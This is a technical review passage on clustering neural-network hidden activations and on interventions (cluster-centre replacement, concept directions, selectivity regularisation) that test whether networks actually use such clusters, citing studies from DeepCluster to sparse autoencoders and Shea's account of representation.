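Suppose there are ten equally common classes, and look-up accuracy is 60% for the trained network, 25% for the untrained copies and 10% with shuffled labels. The trained network is 50 percentage points above chance, but 15 of those points arise without training, so training adds 35. Without the result for the untrained copies, all 50 points would be attributed to training.

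The choice of images can bias the comparison. For example, a control for the symbols study would have to use the same correctly classified images that Lee and Vijayan kept. A fresh random sample would contain harder images and make the untrained network look worse than it is.

The control measures what training adds, but not whether the class labels were responsible. Training on almost any task with photographs changes a network's filters, so isolating the effect of the labels requires a comparison with a network trained on the same images without labels.

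### Class information from training without labels

DeepCluster first removes colour from the images with Sobel filters, which respond to edges. Without this step, most of the network's first-layer filters captured only colour. DeepCluster then alternates between k-means and training the network on the cluster indices, forming new clusters after every pass through ImageNet's 1.3 million images.

In the table, DeepCluster raises layer 4 accuracy from 16.3% to 39.8%, which is 73% of the gain from training on labels. The corresponding figure for layer 5 is 60%. By this measure, grouping similar images can produce most of the class information that a classifier's late layers acquire in training.

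People had already selected ImageNet's photographs and sorted them into balanced classes, which might have helped. Caron and colleagues therefore trained another network on a million random pictures from the photo site Flickr. It scored 67.3 on a separate object-classification test, below the 72.0 reached after training on ImageNet but above the 63.0 of the best competing method that used ImageNet without labels.

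They also measured the agreement between clusters and ImageNet labels directly, using a form of normalised mutual information:

$$\text{NMI}=\frac{I}{\sqrt{H(K)\,H(Y)}}$$

Agreement with the class labels rose during training. The paper plots this as a curve without stating values, and the measure is not corrected for chance. The correction would matter because each of 10,000 equal clusters would contain 130 images, and so at most 130 of the 1,000 classes. Even if the images were assigned at random, such clusters would score about 0.27. If the cluster sizes stay similar, this chance level stays the same throughout training, so the curve's rise is better evidence of a match with the classes than its height.

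The NMI between one round of clusters and the next stayed below 0.8, so many images kept changing clusters while the overall match with the labels improved. The best results on the separate test came with 10,000 clusters, ten times the number of ImageNet classes. Some filters in the last convolutional layer responded to background blur and other effects of photographic style rather than to objects.

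### A denoiser that groups scenes by layout

DeepCluster is a special case because clustering is part of its training. In *Elucidating the representation of images within an unconditional diffusion model denoiser*, Kadkhodaie, Mallat and Simoncelli (2025) studied a network trained without labels or clusters. It is a UNet, a convolutional network that shrinks its channels and then enlarges them. It learned to remove random noise from 64 by 64 pixel ImageNet pictures.

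Kadkhodaie and colleagues averaged each of the 512 channels in the middle block over all locations and noise samples. They then ran k-means on the resulting activation vectors for ImageNet's validation images. Random members of each cluster showed what its images had in common. One cluster contained various circular objects, another contained athletes or dogs on grass, and another contained sea creatures against blue water. Dogs clustered by pose rather than breed. Cars of different makes shared a cluster if they faced the same way, while similar cars facing different ways fell into separate clusters.

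These clusters support the view that the activations encode layout and texture rather than class. Channel averages retain some layout, even though averaging discards positions, because convolutional layers surround the image with zeros, so filters near the edge receive different inputs from those in the middle. In the deep blocks, where each location depends on an area larger than the picture, this edge effect reaches every location, and channel averages can then indicate where large features are.

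To compare the clusters with the human classes, Kadkhodaie and colleagues took 100 random pairs of clusters and measured

$$r=\frac{\lVert\mu_a-\mu_b\rVert}{\sqrt{(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2)/2}}$$

where $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_b$ are the standard deviations of the two clusters along the line between their centres. The ratio was above 2 for every pair. Pairs of ImageNet classes overlapped considerably more.

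A high ratio does not show that there are gaps between the clusters, because k-means also produces high ratios on continuous data. The ratio is about 2.6 for a bell curve cut in half and about 3.5 for neighbouring pieces of an evenly filled line. The comparison with classes is also biased towards the clusters, because k-means is designed to produce compact clusters, while people chose the classes for other reasons.

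In a more convincing test from the same study, the researchers ran k-means on this layer again, starting from the average vectors of the ImageNet classes. The algorithm moved images between groups until it reached clusters much like the earlier ones, based on the general look of the scene. If each image had been closest to the average of its own class, k-means would have stopped at once, with the classes as its clusters.

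Kadkhodaie and colleagues also examined the vectors without clustering them. They generated pictures whose activation vectors matched that of a given photograph. These pictures kept the photograph's large-scale arrangement, but small details appeared in different places. This supports the interpretation of the clusters. The only other evidence is from looking at examples, since the study does not report purity or mutual information with the class labels.

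A denoiser's clusters show that photographs contain enough structure in their layout for compact clusters to form around it. They are not evidence that a classifier groups images by layout, because a denoiser is not trained to separate two breeds of dog.

### Texture categories in twelve classifiers

de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, tested classifiers against labels for texture. They used 5,640 pictures from the Describable Textures Dataset, in which people had sorted images into 47 categories such as "striped", "woven" and "blotchy". The 12 networks, all trained on ImageNet classes, included AlexNet, Inception-v3 and several versions of VGG, ResNet and DenseNet.

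Instead of averaging the channels, they recorded how strongly each pair of channels responded at the same locations. With $F_{im}$ for the activation of channel $i$ at location $m$, the result is a Gram matrix:

$$G_{ij}=\sum_m F_{im}F_{jm}$$

Suppose a channel for vertical lines has the values 1, 0, 1, 0 at four locations. If a channel for red has the same values, the Gram matrix entry for the pair is 2. If the red channel has the values 0, 1, 0, 1, the entry is 0. Unlike the channel averages, which are 0.5 in both cases, the Gram matrix can distinguish red stripes from separate patches of red and stripes.

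De Paolis and colleagues clustered these matrices hierarchically for five layers of each network, stopping at 47 clusters. The best match with the texture categories had about 2.7 bits of mutual information, roughly half the maximum of $\log_2 47\approx5.5$ bits, which corresponds to a homogeneity of about 0.49. Chance alone would give about 0.27 bits if the clusters were equally large, and they corrected their estimates for this kind of bias. The match improved with depth in most networks.

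Clusters can therefore follow texture instead of class, even in the late layers of networks trained to name objects. The match was only partial, since the clusters left half of the uncertainty about the texture category unresolved. Using Gram matrices also favoured texture, because they discard positions and keep the combinations of features that define a texture. K-means on ordinary activation vectors might follow the texture categories less closely. The study did not include untrained networks, so it does not show how much of the match would occur with random filters.

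The researchers had expected networks that resemble the brain more closely to match human texture categories better. They found no significant correlation between how well a network matched those categories and its Brain-Score, a set of tests of how well a network predicts brain activity and human behaviour. But with only 12 networks, a correlation would have had to exceed about 0.58 to be significant.

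A layer whose activations cluster by texture may also contain plenty of information about shape. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks whose answers depended heavily on texture. Linear classifiers applied to the convolutional layers of AlexNet could still identify an object's shape with 77.9% accuracy and its texture with 65.6%. In ResNet-50, just before the final averaging, accuracy was 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture. Texture clusters therefore indicate which differences are largest in a layer, but not what other information it contains.

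### Groups within a class

Codes may also divide inputs more finely than the labels do. CIFAR-100 can be used to test this because its 100 classes are grouped into 20 broader ones. "Flowers", for example, includes orchids, poppies, roses, sunflowers and tulips. In *Intraclass clustering*, Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer (2021) trained networks using only the 20 broad labels and checked whether the networks separated the five subclasses within each broad class.

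They used four measures. One scores how selective a channel is for a subclass, compared with the rest of its broad class:

$$s=\frac{\mu_{\text{sub}}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\sigma_{\text{sub}}+\sigma_{\text{rest}}}$$

If a channel averages 3 for roses and 1 for other flowers, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for both, its selectivity is 2. For each subclass, the study averaged the selectivity of the 30 most selective channels, then took the median over subclasses. Another measure is the silhouette score of the subclasses in a layer. The remaining two measures, which need no subclass labels, divide the variation within a class by the variation over the whole dataset. One does this for single channels, and the other for the distances between images in a layer.

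More than 500 networks took part, and they differed in depth, width and six training settings, such as the learning rate. Nearly all of them classified their training images almost perfectly, so they differed mainly in accuracy on new images. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer ranked the networks by each measure and by this accuracy, and compared the rankings with Kendall's coefficient. It is the share of pairs of networks in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so a value of 0.70 means that 85% of pairs agree. They calculated it for one setting at a time and averaged the results:

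| Networks | Subclass selectivity | Subclass silhouette | Variation in channels | Variation in layers | Best sharpness measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNets, 20 broad classes | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| ResNets, 100 classes | – | – | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| VGG networks, CIFAR-10 | – | – | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

Sharpness measures how easily small changes to a network's weights increase its error. An earlier comparison had found it the most promising predictor of accuracy on new images, but the measures of differences within classes predicted that accuracy better than sharpness did in all three sets of networks.

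Networks that generalise well therefore tend to preserve subgroups. The researchers varied the settings one by one, which makes this correlation harder to attribute to any single setting, but they did not test whether adding or removing subgroups in a trained network changes its accuracy.

All four measures tended to rise with depth. In the last hidden layer, the two based on variation dropped sharply, as neural collapse would predict. The subclass measures did not, because they compare distances within one class and do not depend on how small that class has become relative to the rest. A cluster that looks like a single tight class may still contain separate clusters of roses and tulips.

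One channel gradually came to distinguish rockets from the other vehicles in their class, almost as if "rocket" had been a training label. Few subclasses reached such high selectivity, and it was much weaker for rays, the median case. Large variation within a class can also occur without distinct groups, since a single wide cloud of activations would produce it too.

Carbonnelle (2022), in *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior*, looked for a mechanism in small networks without convolutions, using artificial data with known clusters. Within a class, training raised a neuron's response to the clusters that already activated it most and lowered its response to those that activated it least. As a result, some neurons separated clusters from the same class more strongly than clusters from different classes.

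Subgroup codes lower completeness without lowering homogeneity. If each of the 20 broad classes were split evenly into five pure codes, homogeneity would be 1, completeness about 0.65 and the V-measure about 0.79.

### Patterns that nobody labelled

The subclass test requires labelled subclasses. In *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022) searched for patterns without a list of candidates. They summarised each channel by one or two numbers, usually its average, and divided each number by its largest absolute value over all images so that no channel dominated the distances.

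Bäuerle and colleagues used HDBSCAN, a density-based clustering method, because k-means needs the number of clusters in advance and the number of patterns in a layer is unknown. HDBSCAN gradually raises the density a group of vectors must have to count as a cluster. As this threshold rises, clusters split or vanish, which produces a tree, and vectors in sparse regions are left out of every cluster. They kept the smallest branches of the tree, each with at least five images.

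The patterns followed several properties other than class:

- In the first layer of a network for handwritten digits, the ones fell into separate clusters according to whether they leaned left, leaned right or stood straight. These are subgroups of a class, based on orientation.
- An early layer of Inception V3 grouped pictures of unrelated objects on artificial white backgrounds, which supports background colour.
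- In Inception V3, pictures of the indigo bunting, a blue bird, first appeared among images with uniform backgrounds, then among blue birds, and finally in a cluster for the species. Colour came before class.
- ResNet50 placed a moving van among objects in natural surroundings, then among vehicles, and only at the output among moving vans. The middle code was a broader category.

A late layer of another ResNet had a cluster of images of people holding fish. Almost all of ImageNet's training photographs of tench show somebody holding the fish, so a reader could easily conclude from a count table that the cluster represents tench. The reader would have to look at the images to see that the person may be as important to the pattern as the fish.

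The number of patterns depended on the method. When the researchers used each channel's maximum, the white-background cluster also included photographs with bright areas. When they used averages, the white backgrounds split into three clusters, and adding standard deviations put most of them back into one. Larger samples also tended to produce more patterns. For the ImageNet networks, the usual sample was 1% of the training set, or about 12 images per class, enough for at most two clusters of five within a typical class. HDBSCAN was therefore unlikely to find many subgroups within a class, whatever the layer contained.

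In an informal test, eight machine-learning practitioners gave short titles to groups of images from a paper by Bäuerle and colleagues, and their titles mostly agreed. Bäuerle and colleagues caution that people may agree on a description that does not reflect what the network responds to. The researchers also found fewer patterns in early layers, and these were harder to interpret.

### Class averages and a hierarchy of words

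Two studies from Barcelona looked for activation patterns shared by more than one class. In *A Visual Embedding for the Unsupervised Extraction of Abstract Semantics*, Garcia-Gasulla, Ayguadé and colleagues (2015) ran 20,000 ImageNet pictures through GoogLeNet and joined the activations of 27 layers into one vector per picture, each with more than a million numbers. They averaged the vectors within each of the 1,000 classes and compared the distances between these averages with distances in WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy, for example from "dog" to "mammal" to "living thing".

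For each class, they ranked the other 999 by both kinds of distance. The average correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.44 to 0.49, depending on how they measured distance in WordNet. It was 0.46 for the middle layers alone, 0.41 for the top layers and 0.36 for the bottom ones. On a two-dimensional map, the only clear gap separated living things from everything else, with a few exceptions such as the lobster and the dragonfly.

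The follow-up by Garcia-Gasulla, Moreno and colleagues (2016), in *On the Representativeness of Convolutional Neural Networks Layers*, used 50,000 pictures and applied spectral clustering to the class vectors. Each cluster received the name of the WordNet entry that fitted it best, according to the F1 score:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

$P$ is the share of classes in the cluster that belong to the entry, and $R$ is the share of the entry's classes that lie in the cluster. With two clusters, the best names were "living thing" and "artifact", with an average score close to 0.9. Adding a third cluster separated out means of transport, and adding a fourth separated out mammals. With six or more clusters, birds had their own cluster. VGG19 gave a very similar hierarchy.

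The score needs a chance baseline. If the search allowed WordNet's most general entry, which covers every class, a random half of the classes would score 0.67, because $P$ would be 1 and $R$ would be 0.5. For $k$ equal random clusters, the same entry would give each a score of $2/(k+1)$, or 0.22 for eight clusters. The study's scores fell as the number of clusters rose, but the chance score also falls, so the decline does not necessarily mean that the finer clusters are worse.

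The result supports broad categories as an alternative to class codes, and it fits the peaks for animals and artefacts that Doimo and colleagues later found in ResNet152 using individual images. Like NETtalk's tree, it is weaker evidence on its own because averaging hides how far individual examples scatter. Each class is also a single point in this analysis, so the clustering can only group whole classes. Colour may contribute to the broad split, because animals and plants often appear against grass, leaves or water, and Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues did not repeat the clustering with random weights.

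## Interventions that test whether a network uses its codes

A code can predict a network's answer without helping to produce it, as in the earlier example of cats indoors and dogs outdoors. To compare interventions on that example, suppose a layer has two channels. The first, $h_1$, is 1 for pointed ears and −1 for floppy ears. The second, $h_2$, is 5 for a bright background and −5 for a dark one. The dataset contains 50 cats with pointed ears and 50 dogs with floppy ears, and the background is bright for 45 of the cats and 5 of the dogs. The next layer computes $s=2h_1+0\,h_2$, and the network answers "cat" when $s$ is positive. The network classifies every image correctly and ignores the background.

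K-means with two clusters separates the bright images from the dark ones, with centres at (0.8, 5) and (−0.8, −5). The code is enough to predict the network's answer for 90 of the 100 images, although the background has no effect on it. Some interventions would reveal this and others would not:

| Intervention | Images whose answer changes |
|---|---|
| Reverse the sign of $h_2$ | 0 |
| Replace each vector with its cluster centre | 10 |
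| Move each vector towards the other cluster by the difference between the centres | 90 |

In the last two results, two centres preserve 90% of the answers and moving between clusters reverses 90% of them. Both effects come from the ears, because the centres also differ slightly in $h_1$, so neither result shows that the network uses the codes. A convincing experiment has to establish what else changed along with the code.

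### How a class score responds to a cluster's direction

A sensitivity test asks whether a small step in a cluster's direction would raise the score of a class. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, built such a test into a method called ACE, which they applied to 100 ImageNet classes in the network Inception-V3:

1. Take 50 images of one class and divide each into 15, 50 and 80 segments of similar pixels, to capture textures, parts and whole objects.
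2. Bring each segment to the network's input size and record its activations in a late layer.
3. Run k-means with 25 clusters, keep the 40 segments closest to each centre, and drop clusters that are small or come from only a few images.
4. Find a direction $v$ for each cluster and calculate how the class score responds to it.

The usual way to find $v$ is to train a linear classifier to separate the cluster's activation vectors from those of other images, and to take the direction perpendicular to its boundary. With $s_c$ for the score of class $c$ and $h(x)$ for the activations of image $x$, the sensitivity is

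$$S(x)=\nabla s_c\big(h(x)\big)\cdot v$$

The cluster's importance, called its TCAV score, is the share of the class's images for which $S(x)$ is positive. A score of 0.9 means that a small step along $v$ would raise the class score for 90% of the images. It doesn't measure the size of the increase. Random directions are a necessary comparison because almost any $v$ will score close to 0 or 1 if the gradients for a class all point in much the same direction.

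For police vans, the lettering "Police" was important and the asphalt under the van was not. For basketball, the players' jerseys mattered more than the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues found a jersey in 48 of the 50 basketball training images they checked.

They then tested the scores by changing images. In 1,000 new images, they assigned every segment to its nearest cluster and removed the clusters in order of importance. Removing the top five made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly. Showing only the top five restored roughly 80% of the original accuracy. For comparison, they also removed clusters in random order and in reverse order. However, important clusters may cover more of the image, and removing a large area hurts accuracy regardless of what the area shows.

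A further experiment placed segments from a class's four most important clusters at random positions on a blank image. The network classified more than 80% of these collages correctly for 20 of the 100 classes, and over 40% correctly for more than half of the classes. Random guessing would be correct 0.1% of the time. Patches of striped skin were enough for the network to classify a collage as a zebra.

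These experiments are good evidence that the content of the segments affects the network's answer, but weaker evidence that the network treats each cluster as a unit. ACE found separate clusters for wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces, all with similarly high scores, and Ghorbani and colleagues leave open whether the network represents these surfaces differently. The method is still in use. *FastCAV* (2025) introduced a faster way to calculate the directions and obtained similar explanations.

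Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, also intervened on the input, but measured the response of a single unit instead of a class score. They clustered the patches that activated the unit most, matched each cluster with a description, and generated new pictures from that description. If the description is right, the new pictures should activate the unit too. One unit in a ResNet-18 had two candidate descriptions. Pictures of a "curly dense coat" activated it at a rate of 98%, and pictures of "small round beards" at 26%. Across units in a ResNet-50, the average rate was 86%, compared with 58% for the best earlier method. These experiments do not test whether the network uses the unit.

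### Detecting a concept and changing it

The result of a sensitivity test depends on which direction represents the cluster. In the example of cats and dogs, the linear classifier with the widest margin between the two clusters has the direction (0, 1), so $S(x)$ is zero for every image, which is correct because the background has no effect. Using the difference between the two centres, (1.6, 10), gives a sensitivity of 3.2 for every image, which wrongly suggests that the background always has an effect.

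Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, treat these as two separate directions for each concept. The decoding direction $w$ detects the concept: the value $z=w\cdot x$ for a local activation vector $x$ is high where, for example, the image shows sky. The encoding direction is the one along which $x$ moves when more or less of the concept is present. Earlier work supplied a formula for estimating it:

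$$\hat s=\frac{\operatorname{cov}[x,z]}{\operatorname{var}[z]}$$

Doumanoglou and colleagues find the decoding directions by clustering local activation vectors according to direction. A vector can belong to several clusters, but training keeps the number small. To measure influence, they move the activations along the encoding direction and record the change in the probability of a class. They use a statistical test to compare this change with the effect of random directions.

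The formula assumes that everything else in the activation varies independently of the concept. The cat and dog images violate this assumption because the background and ear channels covary. With $z=h_2$ as the detector of bright backgrounds, the covariance with the ear channel is 4 and the variance of $z$ is 25, so $\hat s=(0.16,\,1)$. A large enough step along this direction changes the network's answer, and a researcher would wrongly attribute the effect of the ears to the background. Moving along an encoding direction is therefore most informative when the researcher has images in which the correlated properties occur separately.

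Doumanoglou and colleagues also use the network's own predictions to guide the search for directions, adding a training term that aligns uncertainty about a concept with uncertainty about the class. They report that their directions were often much easier to interpret than those from standard methods such as principal component analysis, and that the directions could be used to correct a flawed network in a toy setting. Because the search favours directions that affect the network's predictions, random directions are a fairly easy baseline to beat.

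### Replacing an activation with its code

A replacement test discards everything about an activation except its code. The researcher puts the cluster centre $\mu$ in place of the activation vector $h$, runs the remaining layers, and counts how many answers stay the same. For a small residual $\epsilon=h-\mu$, the score of a class changes by

$$s_c(\mu)-s_c(h)\approx-\nabla s_c(h)\cdot\epsilon$$

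A large residual in a direction that later layers ignore costs nothing, and a small one in an important direction can change the answer.

In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) modified transformers, the type of network behind most language models. At chosen points in the network, they replaced the activation vector with a sum of the few code vectors most similar to it in direction, selected from a learned list called the codebook. The network passes on only the selected codes at those points. They had to train the whole network further to make this work. When they kept the network's weights fixed and trained only the codes, performance was significantly worse, so the codes describe the retrained network and not the original one.

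Tamkin and colleagues demonstrated the method on sequences of numbers and on text, not on images. The number sequences came from a machine with 100 states, each of which can lead to ten others. A transformer has attention layers, which combine information from different positions, and feedforward layers, which process each position separately. The table shows the effect of adding codes to one or both kinds of layer:

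| Network | Correct next digit | Valid moves between states |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.4% | 96.8% |
| Attention layers, one code at a time | 46.3% | 96.4% |
| Both kinds of layer, one code at a time | 45.3% | 63.7% |
| Both kinds of layer, 128 codes at a time | 46.4% | 95.8% |

The first column barely changes, partly because the machine chooses its next state at random, so even a perfect network would often guess wrong. The second column shows that a single code per layer lost a good deal of information. A replacement test whose measure is insensitive to that loss makes the codes look better than they are.

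The researchers next replaced the codes for one state with those for another and measured how closely the predictions matched those for the second state. Across 500 random swaps, changing the codes in the feedforward layers moved the predictions most of the way toward those for the new state. When the codes specified both the state and the current digit, the predictions became almost identical to those for the new state. Changing a single feedforward layer, or all the attention layers, had a much smaller effect. This is strong evidence that the codes affect the output, although it comes from the network that made only 63.7% of its moves correctly.

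For text, the loss of accuracy depended on the number of codes. A model with 410 million parameters predicted the next word or word fragment of Wikipedia articles with 50.5% accuracy. When each attention head used eight codes at a time, accuracy fell to 46.7%, about the same as that of an ordinary model with 160 million parameters.

The corresponding test for k-means codes in a trained image classifier requires no retraining. A researcher clusters the activation vectors of one layer, replaces each vector with the centre of its cluster, and measures how often the network still gives its original answer, for several values of $k$. High agreement would show that the centres preserve most of what determines the answers, but it would not identify which property of the images determines them, as the example of cats and dogs shows.

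### Clusters that work only on familiar data

Agreement on ordinary test data may not carry over to other kinds of input. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on sequences of nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and a maximum nesting depth of ten. The task was to predict the type of a closing bracket that came at least ten positions after its opening bracket, which requires finding the most recent bracket that is still open.

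An attention layer finds the matching bracket by comparing vectors. It computes a query for the current position and a key for each available position, then gives the most weight to the positions whose keys best match the query. Friedman and colleagues ran k-means separately on the queries and keys in the second layer, then replaced each vector with its cluster centre. Most clusters corresponded to particular nesting depths, and the key cluster closest to a query cluster usually had the same depth. This suggests that the network matches brackets by depth.

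The version with cluster centres agreed fairly well with the original network on sequences whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On new patterns, the original network remained almost perfect, but the simplified version deviated considerably. A second simplification kept only the directions with the most variation. Four directions were enough for almost complete agreement with the original network on familiar patterns, but not on new ones.

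The simplified versions often chose a bracket whose depth was wrong by an even number, which suggests that they preserved the distinction between odd and even depths but blurred finer differences. Familiar patterns rarely required those differences. The clusters had led to the right general account of the method but left out details that the network needed for new cases.

Sequences with more than ten levels of nesting were also harder for the original network, which solved about 75% of them, and the clusters fitted these sequences less well. The fit might improve if the clustering data included deeper sequences, but Friedman and colleagues suggest that some features would remain hard to capture because they account for little of the variation.

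A second experiment used larger transformers trained to complete Java programs. The researchers simplified these networks by reducing the number of directions and did not test clusters. The simplified networks matched the originals better on Java than on three other programming languages. The gap was largest when the network had to repeat a word from earlier in the program. In that case, simplifying one attention head lowered agreement with the original network to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the other languages. More deeply nested Java programs showed no clear gap.

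These networks are small and process text, so the gap may differ in size in image classifiers. A researcher could easily adapt the design to them by fitting the codes on ordinary photographs, then repeating the replacement on drawings, photographs with unusual backgrounds, or corrupted images that the original network still classifies correctly. Without such a test, high agreement may only mean that the test images are similar to the ones used for clustering.

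### Clusters and sparse autoencoders

K-means gives each vector exactly one code, which is awkward when several independent properties are present at once. Ten properties that can each be present or absent have 1,024 combinations, so k-means would need 1,024 centres to give each combination its own cluster. A sparse autoencoder can describe them all with ten directions because it can use several for the same vector. This makes it the main alternative to clustering for describing hidden activations.

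Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, compared clustering with sparse autoencoders on concept embedding models. These networks first calculate a vector for each of several named concepts and then predict the answer from the vectors. A network trained with the concept "contains vegetables" might also distinguish onions from carrots without labels for either. To find such subconcepts, the researchers applied one of the two methods to the concept's vectors and trained a new network with the results as extra labels.

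They compared the subconcepts with known properties that they had withheld during the first round of training. The table gives the AUROC for recognising these properties and the accuracy on the main task:

| Dataset | Recognition: clusters | Recognition: autoencoder | Task: clusters | Task: autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.94 | 0.93 | 93% | 92% |
| Simple shapes | 0.94 | 0.93 | 88% | 87% |
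| Birds | 0.90 | 0.85 | 76% | 74% |
| Rendered kitchens | 0.86 | 0.88 | 63% | 65% |

Neither method was better in every test. The autoencoder did best on the kitchens, where several ingredients often appear together, though the difference is small. Hill and colleagues prefer it mainly because it needs less computation and produces no duplicates to merge. The two methods also used different rules for matching a subconcept with a known property, so small differences in recognition are hard to interpret.

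The researchers intervened by correcting the new network's subconcepts. If it had missed the onions in a picture, for example, they set that subconcept to "present" and checked whether the final answer improved. These corrections mostly raised accuracy for both kinds of subconcept, though some corrections to the autoencoder's subconcepts had no effect or made the answers very slightly worse. In a control network with the same structure but no labels for the subconcepts, corrections could lower accuracy, so the benefit does not come from the structure alone.

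This shows that the second network uses the discovered subconcepts, but not that the first one did, because the researchers trained the second with the new labels and built it so that its answer depends on them. As with codebook features, the clearest evidence that a network uses discrete codes comes from a network trained to use them.

### Training without class-selective channels

Removing part of a network is the most direct test of whether the network needs it. Researchers have often set single channels to zero and measured the loss in accuracy. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes two weaknesses of this approach. Several channels may carry the same information, so removing one has little effect even if the information is essential. The remaining weights were also trained with that channel present, so the loss in accuracy does not show whether the network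 could have learned the task without it. Removal studies before this paper had produced conflicting results.

They therefore changed the training instead. For each channel, they calculated how strongly it favours one class:

$$\text{SI}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the channel's average activation for its favourite class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ its average for the others. A channel that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. Leavitt and Morcos added the network's mean selectivity to the quantity that training minimises, with a weight that could either discourage or encourage it. They trained 20 networks for each setting:

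| Network and images | Mean selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.22 | From 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | About 20 times lower | About 2% lower |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | About 10 times lower | About 1% lower |

Encouraging selectivity made the networks less accurate. With strong encouragement, accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, fell to about 25%. Class-selective channels are therefore largely unnecessary for good classification, even though networks normally develop them.

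The result is about single channels and does not transfer directly to clusters. If four classes had activation vectors very close to (6, 6), (6, 5), (5, 6) and (5, 5), k-means with four clusters would match the classes perfectly, although each channel's selectivity would be only about 0.06. Leavitt and Morcos checked whether the networks had merely moved selectivity from single channels to combinations of them. As they suppressed single-channel selectivity more strongly, the highest selectivity that any weighted sum of channels could reach also fell. In the last two convolutional layers, however, this maximum hardly changed, and late layers are where codes tend to match classes best.

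Testing codes by removal would require removing the difference between clusters. A researcher could take the component of each activation vector along the line between two cluster centres, set it to the average across all vectors, and compare the damage with that from removing random directions with the same amount of variation. Redundancy would still be a problem, since another layer or direction might carry the same information.

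### Features that clusters miss

A network can also depend on a feature that produces no visible clusters. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to answer two yes-or-no questions about a list of ones and zeros. One answer depended on a simple weighted sum of the inputs and the other on a complicated combination of them. The network learned to answer both perfectly on new inputs.

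In the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for more than 50% of the variance and the hard feature for about 5%. Along the directions with the most variation, the activation vectors formed clear groups according to the easy feature, but the hard feature had no visible influence. The step from this layer to the output was equally simple for both questions, so the difference in variance did not reflect a difference in how much the network's answers depended on each feature.

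K-means is especially prone to this bias because it minimises squared distances. Grouping the vectors by the easy feature would remove more than half of the total squared distance, while grouping them by the hard one would remove about a twentieth. With two clusters, the codes would therefore follow the easy feature. A look-up prediction from these codes would do well on the easy feature but, if the two features are independent, no better than chance on the hard one.

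Part of the bias arises because networks tend to learn simple features first, and features learned first take up more of the variance. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Another cause is that networks can compute a complicated feature in several ways. For example, a network can determine whether exactly one of two inputs is on by detecting each of the two possible cases, or by detecting "at least one" and subtracting "both". These methods produce different hidden activations, and a mixture of them spreads the feature's variance over more directions.

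Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in convolutional networks and transformers, and for features that are common in the training data. This is related to Hermann and Lampinen's earlier finding that colour becomes easier to decode than shape when both predict the label. If a layer's clusters follow colour, their prominence is therefore a poor guide to how much the network's answer depends on colour.

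### When a cluster counts as a representation

In *Content and Its Vehicles in Connectionist Systems* (2007), Nicholas Shea argued that anyone who attributes content to a connectionist system (a neural network) should be explicit about the vehicles of that content, meaning whatever in the network does the representing. He proposed that in some networks the vehicles are clusters in a hidden layer's state space, where each activation vector is a point.

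Shea's argument starts from the fact that some networks learn to classify a set of samples and then classify new samples correctly. He argues that vindicating the standard explanation of this ability requires attributing content to the clusters. For example, the exact activation vector of a new dog photograph has probably never occurred before, so the explanation must refer to something the photograph shares with the training images. If the vector lands in a cluster that formed around dogs, and the later layers turn vectors from that cluster into the answer "dog", then membership of the cluster could explain the correct classification.

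Lampinen and colleagues adopt a later, pragmatic criterion that doesn't require clusters, which they attribute to work by Cao from 2022. By this criterion, a pattern of activity represents something if an observer can reliably decode the information from it and if intervening on the pattern changes the system's behaviour in the expected way.

In the example of cats and dogs, the bright and dark clusters meet the decoding condition for the background, but they fail the causal condition because changing the background channel alone has no effect. New images from the same source would fall into these clusters, and their codes would predict the right answer about 90% of the time. This is a problem for Shea's argument only if prediction is enough for content. The correct explanation of the network's success refers to ears, so under Shea's argument, the clusters have no content related to the answer.

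The closest test of Shea's explanation is to replace the network's activations for new inputs with cluster centres. If the network still succeeds, cluster membership is enough to account for its success. In the bracket experiment by Friedman and colleagues, the original network generalised to new patterns almost perfectly, but the version with centres did not. Differences within the clusters therefore contributed to the generalisation that Shea wanted to explain. This is evidence against those particular clusters as the vehicles of representation, but not against his proposal as a whole, because the proposal covers only some networks and finer clusters might have done better.

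Other experiments do better on the causal condition. Tamkin and colleagues could decode the state from a code, and swapping the code changed the predictions as expected, so their codes qualify as representations in the retrained network. The subconcepts of Hill and colleagues qualify in the same restricted sense, at least where a correction improved the answer. ACE's segments clearly affect the output, but the experiments changed pixels and estimated responses to small steps, so they do not show whether the cluster itself is what affects the output. The results of Leavitt and Morcos concern whether class-selective channels are indispensable, which neither criterion requires. An ordinary network may use such channels even though another network can learn the task without them.

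The two criteria differ most clearly on the hard feature in the experiment described by Lampinen and colleagues. They state that this feature satisfies both the decoding and the causal condition, so it counts as a representation on the pragmatic view. But it accounts for only about 5% of the variance and forms no visible groups along the main directions, so a search for representational vehicles that relied on the most prominent clusters would miss it.
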